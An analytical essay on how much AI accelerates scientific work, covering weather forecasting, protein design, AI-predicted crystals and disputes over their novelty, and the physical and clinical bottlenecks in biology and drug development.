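Researchers can test a weather model on stored records by forecasting a past year that they kept out of the training data, instead of waiting ten days to check each new ten-day forecast. If each forecast takes a minute, a year of daily forecasts takes about six hours. No regulator has to approve a better forecast, and several AI models were in routine use by 2025. IFP estimates that GenCast, GraphCast's successor, cost about $10,000 to train.

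But these models still need physics and measurements. GraphCast requires an accurate estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which conventional software assembles from observations. In 2025, a system called Aardvark Weather replaced that step as well, but it still relies on satellites for observations. And because weather is chaotic, no method can forecast it accurately very far ahead.

Climate scientists have benefited less, although they use much of the same data, because they want to predict the atmosphere decades from now, when it may be in a state that no dataset contains. Extreme weather raises a similar problem on a shorter timescale. ERA5 covers less than a century, so it may contain no once-in-a-century storm for a given place, and a model can score very well on average and still fail on the storms that matter most.

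### Testing the dataset hypothesis

In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets, more than algorithms, had held back AI itself. The essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of six breakthroughs:

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
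| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | less than 1 year |
| Watson's victory at the quiz *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's recognition of objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross concludes that the right dataset might bring a breakthrough several times sooner than a new algorithm would.

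Wissner-Gross chose only six examples, all famous successes. A fair test would also include large datasets that produced no breakthrough. The table leaves out computing power, though Deep Blue relied on custom chips that could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. The dataset ages are also debatable. Watson's documents were a year old because its developers had recently updated them, but Wikipedia, one of the main sources, had existed for a decade.

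AlphaFold shows the opposite pattern. When it won CASP in 2020, the Protein Data Bank was 49 years old, while the transformer, a type of neural network from which AlphaFold borrowed important ideas, was three. Nobody knew in advance how many structures would be enough, so even if the Data Bank had only recently become large enough, a version of the hypothesis based on its size would not have helped anyone predict the date of AlphaFold's success.

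In a much larger study from September 2026, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson collected 2,507 comparisons between AI and other methods of analysis from 268 papers in 27 disciplines. AI was both better and cheaper to run in 38.3 percent of the comparisons in earth and space science, but in only 8.0 percent of those in the life sciences.

Part of this gap comes from what scientists compare AI with. Physical simulations are expensive, so AI can easily be cheaper. Ordinary statistical methods cost very little:

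| AI's result | Compared with statistics | Compared with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

About 45 percent of the comparisons in earth and space science are with simulations, while those in the life sciences are overwhelmingly with statistics. Its mix of comparisons alone would give earth and space science a figure of about 26 percent, which is 12 percentage points below its actual figure. Something else must account for the difference, because the physical modelling sciences have almost the same mix and reached only 21.7 percent.

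Better data could be the reason, but Manso and colleagues did not measure how much data each field had, and some of their results do not fit this explanation well. The life sciences came last despite their enormous public databases. Environmental and agricultural science came second, with 27.3 percent, although Stanford HAI says that agriculture still has few shared datasets for comparing models. That category also includes environmental fields with better data, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

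The 8.0 percent figure also understates how useful AI is to biologists. AI performed better than statistical methods in about 73 percent of comparisons in the life sciences, almost exactly the same share as across all fields. It needed more computing time in most of the life-science comparisons, but an analysis that takes ten minutes instead of one adds little to a six-month experiment.

The study covers papers only up to early 2025, so it misses the most recent models. AI was already improving quickly relative to simulations. It was both better and cheaper in 30.5 percent of comparisons with them from 2016 to 2019, and in 49.5 percent from 2020 to 2024. The study also examines methods of analysis, not AI agents that choose questions and plan experiments. Recent work on protein design suggests that a general-purpose agent might need less data from any one field.

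### From predicting proteins to designing them

Protein designers work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold. They start with a task, such as attaching to a molecule involved in a disease, and look for a protein that can do it. No database contains the answer, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported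 a rate of 19 percent, but the two sets of experiments used different targets, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

The results varied greatly by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each, the success rates were about 28 percent and 1.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need to test about seven designs on the easier target and about 150 on the harder one. It can test all 150 at once, so a low success rate mainly raises the cost rather than lengthening the test cycle.

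GPT-6 did better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six antibody fragments, and 70 percent of the 182 new versions bound to their target.

These results still relied on specialised data, although OpenAI trained GPT-6 as a general-purpose model. Its training material probably included much of what biologists have learned from the Protein Data Bank, and the models that helped to choose the candidates also learned from measured structures. GPT-6 is still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Once a protein binds to its target, researchers have to check whether it sticks to the wrong molecules, remains stable, has the desired effect and is safe.

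### When a dataset is unnecessary or misleading

Mathematicians don't need a large collection of existing proofs to train AI if a proof checker can mark the model's attempts. The same is true of games. Deep Blue had a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far better from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Even the last "dataset" in Wissner-Gross's table is a simulator with more than 50 Atari games, which the AI played to produce its own data.

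An accurate simulator can also produce data for science. Chemists used quantum-mechanical calculations to build OMol25, a dataset of over 100 million results, without doing lab experiments. But simulating more atoms means accepting less accuracy. Du explains that computers can solve the full quantum equations for only tens of atoms. A common approximation can handle hundreds, and much cruder rules can handle millions. An AI model trained on approximate results will usually learn their errors too.

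Biologists rarely have a reliable simulator. A physicist can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. A human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, and nobody has found a similarly short list of numbers that predicts how the cell will behave.

Researchers have plenty of DNA sequences, and the AI model Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. But sequences may be the wrong kind of data. They record what evolution kept and don't directly show what would happen if a drug blocked one of a cell's proteins. Stanford HAI reports that data on such interventions remain scarce.

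More data of the wrong kind can make researchers more confident in a mistake. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records may show that people who took it died more often, even if it helped them. Ten million more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. A trial that assigned the drug at random to a thousand people could be far more informative.

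The way scientists build a dataset can also introduce errors. They produce ERA5 by adjusting a physical model to match observations, and the adjustments can break physical laws, for example by creating energy from nothing. IFP warns that AI may learn these errors along with the real physical laws.

A useful dataset also doesn't have to be enormous. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) traces much of the early progress in image recognition to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny labelled pictures. It was small enough for researchers to test new designs on a personal computer and large enough to show which ones worked.

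### Building the missing datasets

Collecting data can cost far more than training a model. The American branch of the Protein Data Bank has estimated that replacing its archive would cost about $20 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. IFP estimates that the final training run for Evo 2 cost around $10 million.

More money could at least speed up the work. Duraisamy guessed that AlphaFold drew on 100,000 years of doctoral research, or a year for each protein. Most structures do not depend on one another, so 10,000 researchers could in principle have measured them all in ten years.

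Some data already exist but are scattered or badly labelled. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 workshop which found that fusion scientists spend more than 70 percent of their time organising data. If AI did all of that work instantly, they could work about 3.3 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, but they would still have to wait for their next machine. AI cannot recover a measurement that nobody wrote down, so the IFP authors want funders to agree on standards and pay for shared databases. The US National Institutes of Health planned to spend $130 million over four years on Bridge2AI, a programme to build well-organised medical and biological datasets.

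Where scientists know how to make the measurements they need but have too few of them, robots could make many of the rest. OpenBind, a British project, plans to collect 20 times as much data on how drugs bind to proteins as the world gathered in the past 50 years. If that took five years, the project would collect data at 200 times the previous average rate. The British government committed up to £8 million to start it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has offered up to $100 million for a network of automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely.

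Datasets that need new instruments are the slowest to build. Biologists would like to follow many kinds of molecules at once inside a living cell, but the technology is still developing. IFP recommends that funders agree on which instruments a field needs and pay for them directly. AI could help design the instruments, but engineers would still have to build them and biologists would have to check what they measure. Seismologists already have good instruments but few records of very large earthquakes, and they have to wait for more to occur.

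## New materials

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), chemists' counterpart to the Protein Data Bank, contains about 220,000 crystal structures measured in laboratories. AI can now propose new crystals orders of magnitude faster than chemists can make them, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026).

A better battery or magnet takes more than a proposal. Someone has to make a sample, check that it is the intended compound, measure how well it works and find a way to produce it reliably. Rough times for one candidate are:

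| Step | Typical time | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate whether the crystal is stable | under a second to a day | replaces most slow quantum calculations with quick estimates |
| Make a sample | hours to weeks | suggests ingredients and temperatures, and can direct robots |
| Identify the sample with X-rays | minutes to measure, sometimes days to interpret | proposes an identification, not always correctly |
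| Measure its properties | hours to years | chooses experiments and predicts slow results from early ones |
| Scale up production and qualify the material for use | years | little so far |

Some researchers consider a crystal discovered once a calculation shows it should be stable, while others wait until someone has made it or found a use for it. Several disputes about AI and materials stem from this difference.

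### Which crystals should exist

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into another crystal or a mixture of compounds. Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 600 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the separate elements, and a chemist wants to know whether A₃B would also be stable. A₃B could split into AB and pure A, with half of the atoms in each, and this mixture would be 300 meV per atom below the separate elements. If A₃B is 340 meV per atom below them, it is 40 meV lower than the mixture and should be stable. If it is only 260 meV below them, it should tend to split.

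On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest energies that any crystal or mixture can reach form a boundary called the convex hull. At 260 meV, A₃B would be 40 meV per atom above the hull. A stable compound lies on the hull, but many real materials, such as diamond, last despite being slightly unstable. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the materials in the ICSD are stable and that 90 percent of the others are within 67 meV of the hull.

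Chemists usually calculate these energies with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics that takes a lot of computing. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, used a neural network to choose which calculations to run. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. The network estimated their energies, and the team checked the promising ones with density functional theory and added the results to the network's training data. After six rounds, more than 80 percent of the structures the network picked passed the check, up from less than 6 percent at the start.

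GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases. Many were unstable relative to other new structures, so only 381,000 remained on the convex hull once it included all the new entries. Merchant and colleagues called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials.

The GNoME paper's best evidence is that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, which shows that the method can find real crystals. But those 736 are not a random sample of GNoME's list, so they don't show what share of the 381,000 structures anyone could make.

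### Real crystals are often disordered

Table salt is sodium chloride, and potassium chloride has the same crystal structure. If the two mix, each metal site in the crystal holds either a sodium or a potassium atom, more or less at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own sites. Density functional theory works on a small block of atoms that repeats forever, so a standard search considers only ordered crystals.

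The calculations also assume a temperature of absolute zero, while chemists often make crystals at around 1,000 °C. Heat favours disorder because a crystal settles into the state with the lowest free energy:

free energy = energy − temperature × entropy

If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the disorder adds *k* ln 2 of entropy per site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C (1,273 kelvin), this lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per site. An ordered arrangement can be more stable only if its energy is lower than that of the disordered one by more than this amount. For two very similar elements, the difference is usually much smaller, because swapping one for the other hardly changes the energy.

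In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found this problem throughout GNoME's results. One predicted compound has terbium and samarium on separate sites, although they have the same charge and almost the same size. If they mix, as they almost certainly would, the compound is a variation on a known crystal type. Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten of the stable entries at random and found a known relative for every one. Ten is a small sample, but finding relatives for all ten would be unlikely if fewer than about three quarters of all the entries had them.

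They also counted nearly 42,000 entries, about 11 percent, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. They welcomed the approach but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) later checked the whole list in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*. They trained a model to predict from a formula whether elements would share sites, using the ICSD, where 47 percent of the structures have some kind of disorder. The model was right about 90 percent of the time on known crystals. It rated 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's predictions as likely to be disordered.

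In its stricter setting, which gives the 80 percent figure, the model wrongly flagged just under 5 percent of the known ordered crystals, so ordinary errors can't explain such a high number. A more serious doubt is that GNoME's formulas are unlike those the model learned from, and often contain more elements. Jakob and colleagues therefore consider the result quite uncertain. They still consider databases like GNoME valuable, partly because calculations on an ordered crystal can give a rough idea of how its disordered version behaves.

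### What counts as new

In November 2023, on the same day as the GNoME paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Berkeley published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. It describes the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A model trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways to make a target compound. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software plans another recipe.

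X-rays bounce off the layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at certain angles, which help identify it. An ordered crystal may have peaks that a disordered one lacks. But the strength of a peak depends on how many electrons the atoms have, so these extra peaks can be too faint to see if two elements have similar numbers of electrons.

The A-Lab team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none were new. In their view, about two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had misidentified as its ordered targets. They also objected to the software's test for success, which looked for signs of the target without first checking whether known compounds could produce the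 same peaks.

One of the targets, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, shows how easily this can happen. Chemists already knew ZnCr₂O₄. If iron replaces a quarter of its chromium at random, the result has exactly the same proportions as the target. Chromium has 24 electrons and iron has 26, so X-rays barely distinguish them. Software can at least find such relatives quickly. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports that an automated search took seconds to find close matches in the ICSD for all 43 compounds the A-Lab had made, two of them with human help.

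The Berkeley team eventually replied in *Nature* with *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), which removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because it had been in the training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes. The team re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, upheld 36 of the successes and judged four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

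By that standard, the A-Lab made most of its target materials, which is an achievement in automation but not evidence that robots discovered dozens of materials in under three weeks.

A similar problem affected MatterGen, a Microsoft model that invents crystals instead of altering known ones. It starts with atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible crystal. Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (2023) reported in *MatterGen* that its structures were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier models. Users can also ask for a property, such as stiffness. In a later test, Microsoft's researchers asked for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They chose TaCr₂O₆ from the suggestions, and the sample their collaborators made measured 169 gigapascals.

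The researchers reported that tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample, but presented it as a new material. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that it was identical to a compound first described in 1971, which was in MatterGen's training data under a slightly different formula. Its stiffness was reasonably close to the requested value, so MatterGen may be useful for finding materials with a given property, but the experiment did not show that it could find an unknown one.

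AI can also miss new crystals. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, grew two compounds of a rare-earth metal, nickel and tin by ordinary methods and found a type of structure that nobody had reported. Neither MatterGen nor a rival model produced it when given the formula and a limited number of attempts. Databases listed a different structure for this family of compounds, an error copied from the literature. Density functional theory correctly rated the new structure as more stable than the listed one, so a calculation could have picked the right structure if anyone had proposed it.

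### How often predicted compounds form

In a stricter test than the A-Lab's, a University of Florida team tried to make 34 compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly so (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, which takes minutes, and then kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle.

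| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| An ordered compound with the target formula | 8 |
| A disordered crystal | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something they could not identify | 4 |

The team found in a later, more thorough search that three of the eight ordered compounds were already in the literature. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new. These are among the clearest cases of chemists confirming someone else's prediction, though the databases rely mainly on conventional quantum calculations and nobody has shown that the compounds are useful.

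Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one of the databases, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Better filters could avoid many of the failures. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, a favourable energy and atoms that would return to their places after a small push. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. Using these filters would have cut the number of experiments from 34 to 11 and still produced all eight compounds. But the team found this pattern after seeing the results, so the filters may not work as well on new targets.

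Chemical knowledge can help even more. In an earlier project described by Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and others searched one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 they attempted. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

### Making and measuring

Knowing that a compound is stable doesn't tell researchers how to make it. Only 30 percent of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. For one calcium iron phosphate, the obvious ingredients first formed two other compounds, which left little energy to drive the last step, only 8 meV per atom. The software found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 percent. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 had reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of them by grinding the samples again and heating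 them to higher temperatures, which the robots couldn't do.

AI is getting better at choosing recipes for making materials. *Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model for end-to-end inorganic crystal synthesis planning* (2026) tested a system, which used a database of older work, on 47 materials that chemists first made between 2021 and 2026. The system picked the right general method, such as high pressure or slow evaporation, for 41 of them. Choosing the exact ingredients and temperatures is harder.

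Predicting whether any recipe exists is even harder. Schlesinger and colleagues found that four published models too often predicted that chemists could make a compound. They call synthesis the primary bottleneck in materials discovery. One difficulty is that chemists rarely publish failures, so there are few examples of compounds that nobody could make to train models on.

General-purpose models also rarely propose materials with a plausible recipe. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tested seven models from mid-2026 on finding insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked chips. The best model found four candidates per run that passed the calculations. Only one candidate from all seven models had a plausible recipe.

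Recent work on superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, shows that AI speeds up finding candidate materials more than making and testing them. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) reports that an AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of chip time and identified 68,000 possible superconductors. The researchers have made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct. A laboratory as fast as the A-Lab, which tries about 21 recipes a day, would need nine years to try one recipe for each of the rest.

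The best of the four works only below 6.5 kelvin, a lower temperature than the niobium-titanium wire already used in hospital scanners requires. The argument about novelty may also come up again with one of them, HfZrRe₄, because hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar elements and its formula matches an even mixture of two known compounds, HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂.

In another project, led by Aalto University in Finland, researchers used machine learning and quantum calculations to identify two superconductors. A team at Rice University in Texas then made both and measured their superconductivity, according to 张 (2026) in *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径*.

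More robots could shorten the nine years, since ten laboratories working in parallel could finish in under one. Several companies are pursuing this approach, though the sources cited here describe plans rather than results. Periodic Labs, whose founders include a leader of the GNoME project, raised $300 million to build laboratories where robots mix and heat powders. Midha (2025), whose firm led the investment, explains in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that AI models will learn from the results, including the failures, much as they learn mathematics from a proof checker. Lila Sciences is also building AI-directed laboratories and hopes to cut the time to discover a material from decades to a few years or less, according to MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025).

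The comparison with a proof checker is also limited, because testing a material in a furnace takes hours and can give a wrong result, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

So far, robots have not considerably changed how fast chemists make new materials overall, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration*. They have mainly widened the range of work a machine can do. The original A-Lab could handle only compounds that survive in air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a successor that works in a sealed chamber and uses language models to help plan experiments on lithium compounds for batteries.

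AI has done more to shorten some measurements. To find out how long a battery lasts, researchers normally charge and drain it until it wears out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how Attia and colleagues predicted battery life from the first part of each test and let software choose what to try next. In 16 days, they screened 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. They estimated that testing every method to the end would have taken more than 500 days, about 31 times as long. They still had to run the most promising methods to the end to confirm the predictions.

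### A study that MIT disowned

None of this measures how much AI speeds up a whole research department. For a few months, one study seemed to measure it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, team by team in random order.

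Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. The best scientists supposedly almost doubled their output, because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while the weakest third gained little. The press covered the paper widely, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

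In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials raised doubts about the paper with the two economists, who reported the doubts to MIT. After an internal review, the university announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's withdrawal and said the author was no longer at MIT. MIT did not publish the review, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found.

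The gains shrank at each later stage, as one would expect if testing and development limit progress. This pattern may have made the numbers more believable, but they still aren't evidence. No comparable experiment has replaced the study, so estimates of the overall speed-up in materials research are still mostly guesses.

### From a sample to a product

A few grams of powder may be enough to measure a property, but a manufacturer may need tonnes of consistent quality from affordable ingredients. A compound with one excellent property can also fail because of another. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* mentions a robotic search for battery liquids that conduct well, after which researchers still had to test the liquids in complete batteries.

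Qualification means gathering enough evidence that a material will be safe and reliable in a particular use. It can take years even when manufacturers already know how to make the material. Researchers led by Idaho National Laboratory spent 12 years getting approval to use Alloy 617, a nickel alloy, in high-temperature nuclear reactors, although industry had used it for decades. Metal under load slowly stretches at high temperature, so engineers had to show that the alloy would hold its shape over a reactor's lifetime. Engineers can speed up such tests somewhat by adding heat or load, as chip makers do. A new pigment or phone case needs far less evidence than a reactor alloy.

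The speed-up depends heavily on whether the goal is a first working sample or a finished product. A material might take two years to predict, three to make and measure, and ten to scale up and qualify. If AI makes prediction instant and making and measuring ten times as fast, but scale-up and qualification still take ten years, the first working sample arrives after about four months instead of five years, which is 17x faster. The finished product takes 10.3 years instead of 15, which is less than 1.5x faster.

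Delays of this kind were common long before AI. In 1987 physicists discovered that a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper superconducts at 93 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can maintain, and other laboratories repeated the result within weeks. But the ceramic was brittle, and manufacturers needed decades to learn to make it into long, flexible tape. Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested its first large magnet made from such tape in 2021, 34 years after the discovery.

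## Biology and medicine

Testing a medicine takes time because doctors have to give it to patients and wait for the disease to respond. They can't speed this up the way engineers can heat an alloy to learn sooner how it will age. Finding a medicine worth testing may also take years of work with cells and animals. A result in biology can be a discovery about cells, a molecule that treats mice, or evidence that a drug helps people. AI has so far helped much more with the early research than with the clinical trials that show whether a drug helps people.

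### In the laboratory

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing a paper. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. The paper collects 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either small (below 3x) or very large (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones). From these, it estimates that 2025 AI could make research about 2x faster, and that future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by 100x and physical ones by 25x.

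The largest speedups come from narrow tasks under good conditions. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person would have managed by hand. It did this by working around the clock on 16 samples at a time, and no single reaction went 40 times faster. A chemist who needs the result of one reaction before choosing the next would gain much less.

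Suppose a project is half cognitive and half physical work, and AI reaches the full speed-ups of 100x for cognitive work and 25x for physical work. The project then takes 0.5/100 + 0.5/25 = 0.025 of its original time, a speed-up of 40x. If 10 percent of the original time is instead waiting that nobody can shorten, with the rest split equally, the total becomes 0.45/100 + 0.45/25 + 0.1 = 0.1225, and the speed-up falls to about 8x. Waiting takes up more than four fifths of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast AI and robots would raise the speed-up only to 10x.

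Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior researchers to apply the estimates to projects they had led. The projects had taken six years on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73 percent of that time. All seven who answered the question about experiment design thought 100x was too high. Seven of the eight thought 100x was too high for generating hypotheses, and seven of the eight thought 25x was too high for carrying out experiments. The researchers were more willing to believe the estimates for ethics approval and writing papers.

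Eight people is a very small sample, and none had worked with an AI system as capable as the one in the question. Their doubts about physical work are easier to defend because they cited specific delays. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after treatment.

Most other delays come from work waiting in queues. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, though each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. AI reviewers could remove most of that wait if journals trusted them. All eight experts thought the time scientists need to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

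### Waiting for living things

Many experiments have to wait for cells to grow. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day. Growing one cell into a million takes about 20 doublings, which is less than seven hours for *E. coli* and nearly three weeks for human cells. Inserting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week.

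Experiments on animals take longer. Laboratory mice usually live for two to three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. Robots can feed and weigh more mice at once, but they can't make the mice age faster.

Biologists can avoid some of these waits by changing the organism or the method. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, so one cell could become a million in about three hours. McCarty also suggests finding ways to copy DNA without growing it inside living cells, which could save a day or two per experiment. AI might help with both, and small savings would add up because many laboratories use the same basic methods.

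Cost limits the number of experiments too. Making DNA to order cost about $20 per letter in 2000 and about $0.10 by 2020, but the price then stopped falling. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. An AI system can design a million such proteins overnight, but the DNA to test them all would cost about $300 million.

Laboratory automation is also harder in biology than in chemistry, because experiments go wrong in ways that robots aren't programmed to detect. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, who spent six months finding out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. An AI system might have identified the gasket as a possible cause earlier, but a robot would have had to detect an oily film on the dish.

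For now, people often do the physical work while AI plans it. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) includes FutureHouse's system Robin among the AI agents that propose hypotheses and help design experiments. Robin suggested that ripasudil, an existing eye drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People tested the idea on cells, and Robin analysed their data. This shortened the search for a candidate, but tests on cells can't show whether the drug would preserve patients' sight.

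### From a candidate to a medicine

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and improve the molecule until it is a plausible drug. In preclinical work, researchers test the candidate in cells and animals to learn how the body handles it and whether it is poisonous. If regulators agree it is safe enough to try, trials in people begin.

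| Stage | Main question | People | Average time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | none | 1.3 years | 91% |

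The trial sizes are from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which credits the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The times and success rates are from an analysis of 2011 to 2020 by the American trade group BIO. Multiplying the rates gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8 percent chance of approval. The four stages together take 10.5 years. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the whole process, including discovery, at 12 to 15 years.

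The FDA says a typical phase 1 trial takes several months. The average of 2.3 years is longer, probably because it includes preparation, analysis and the gap before the next trial. AI could shorten much of that extra time. The rest of the clinical stage is mainly recruitment, follow-up and review, which would shrink by very different amounts.

**Recruitment** time can shrink a lot. AI can search medical records for suitable patients and predict which hospitals will enrol them. But a large trial may involve hundreds of hospitals, each with its own contracts and staff. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor in health companies, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with negotiating and starting work at all these sites.

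Better organisation can speed up some clinical trials without AI. In March 2020, British researchers started RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. They used short forms, simple rules and a health service that already linked the hospitals. Within about three months, they had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Fast recruitment shortened the trial because the main outcome, survival after 28 days, could be measured soon after each patient joined.

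The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on how well the drug works. In a standard comparison of two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. Each group therefore needs 400 people if *d* is 0.2, but only 25 if it is 0.8. This supports Amodei's argument that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to measure drugs that barely work. A trial of a much better drug would still need enough patients to reveal its side effects.

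**Follow-up** is the time between treating patients and measuring the outcome. Its length depends on the disease, so researchers can't shorten it much unless they measure a different outcome.

**Review** could shrink to weeks, but it takes up little of a drug's total development time. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application for a new drug, or six months for a priority one. In 2025 it started a programme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months. Instant review would make a drug's 13-year development only about 1.1x faster.

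### The COVID-19 vaccines

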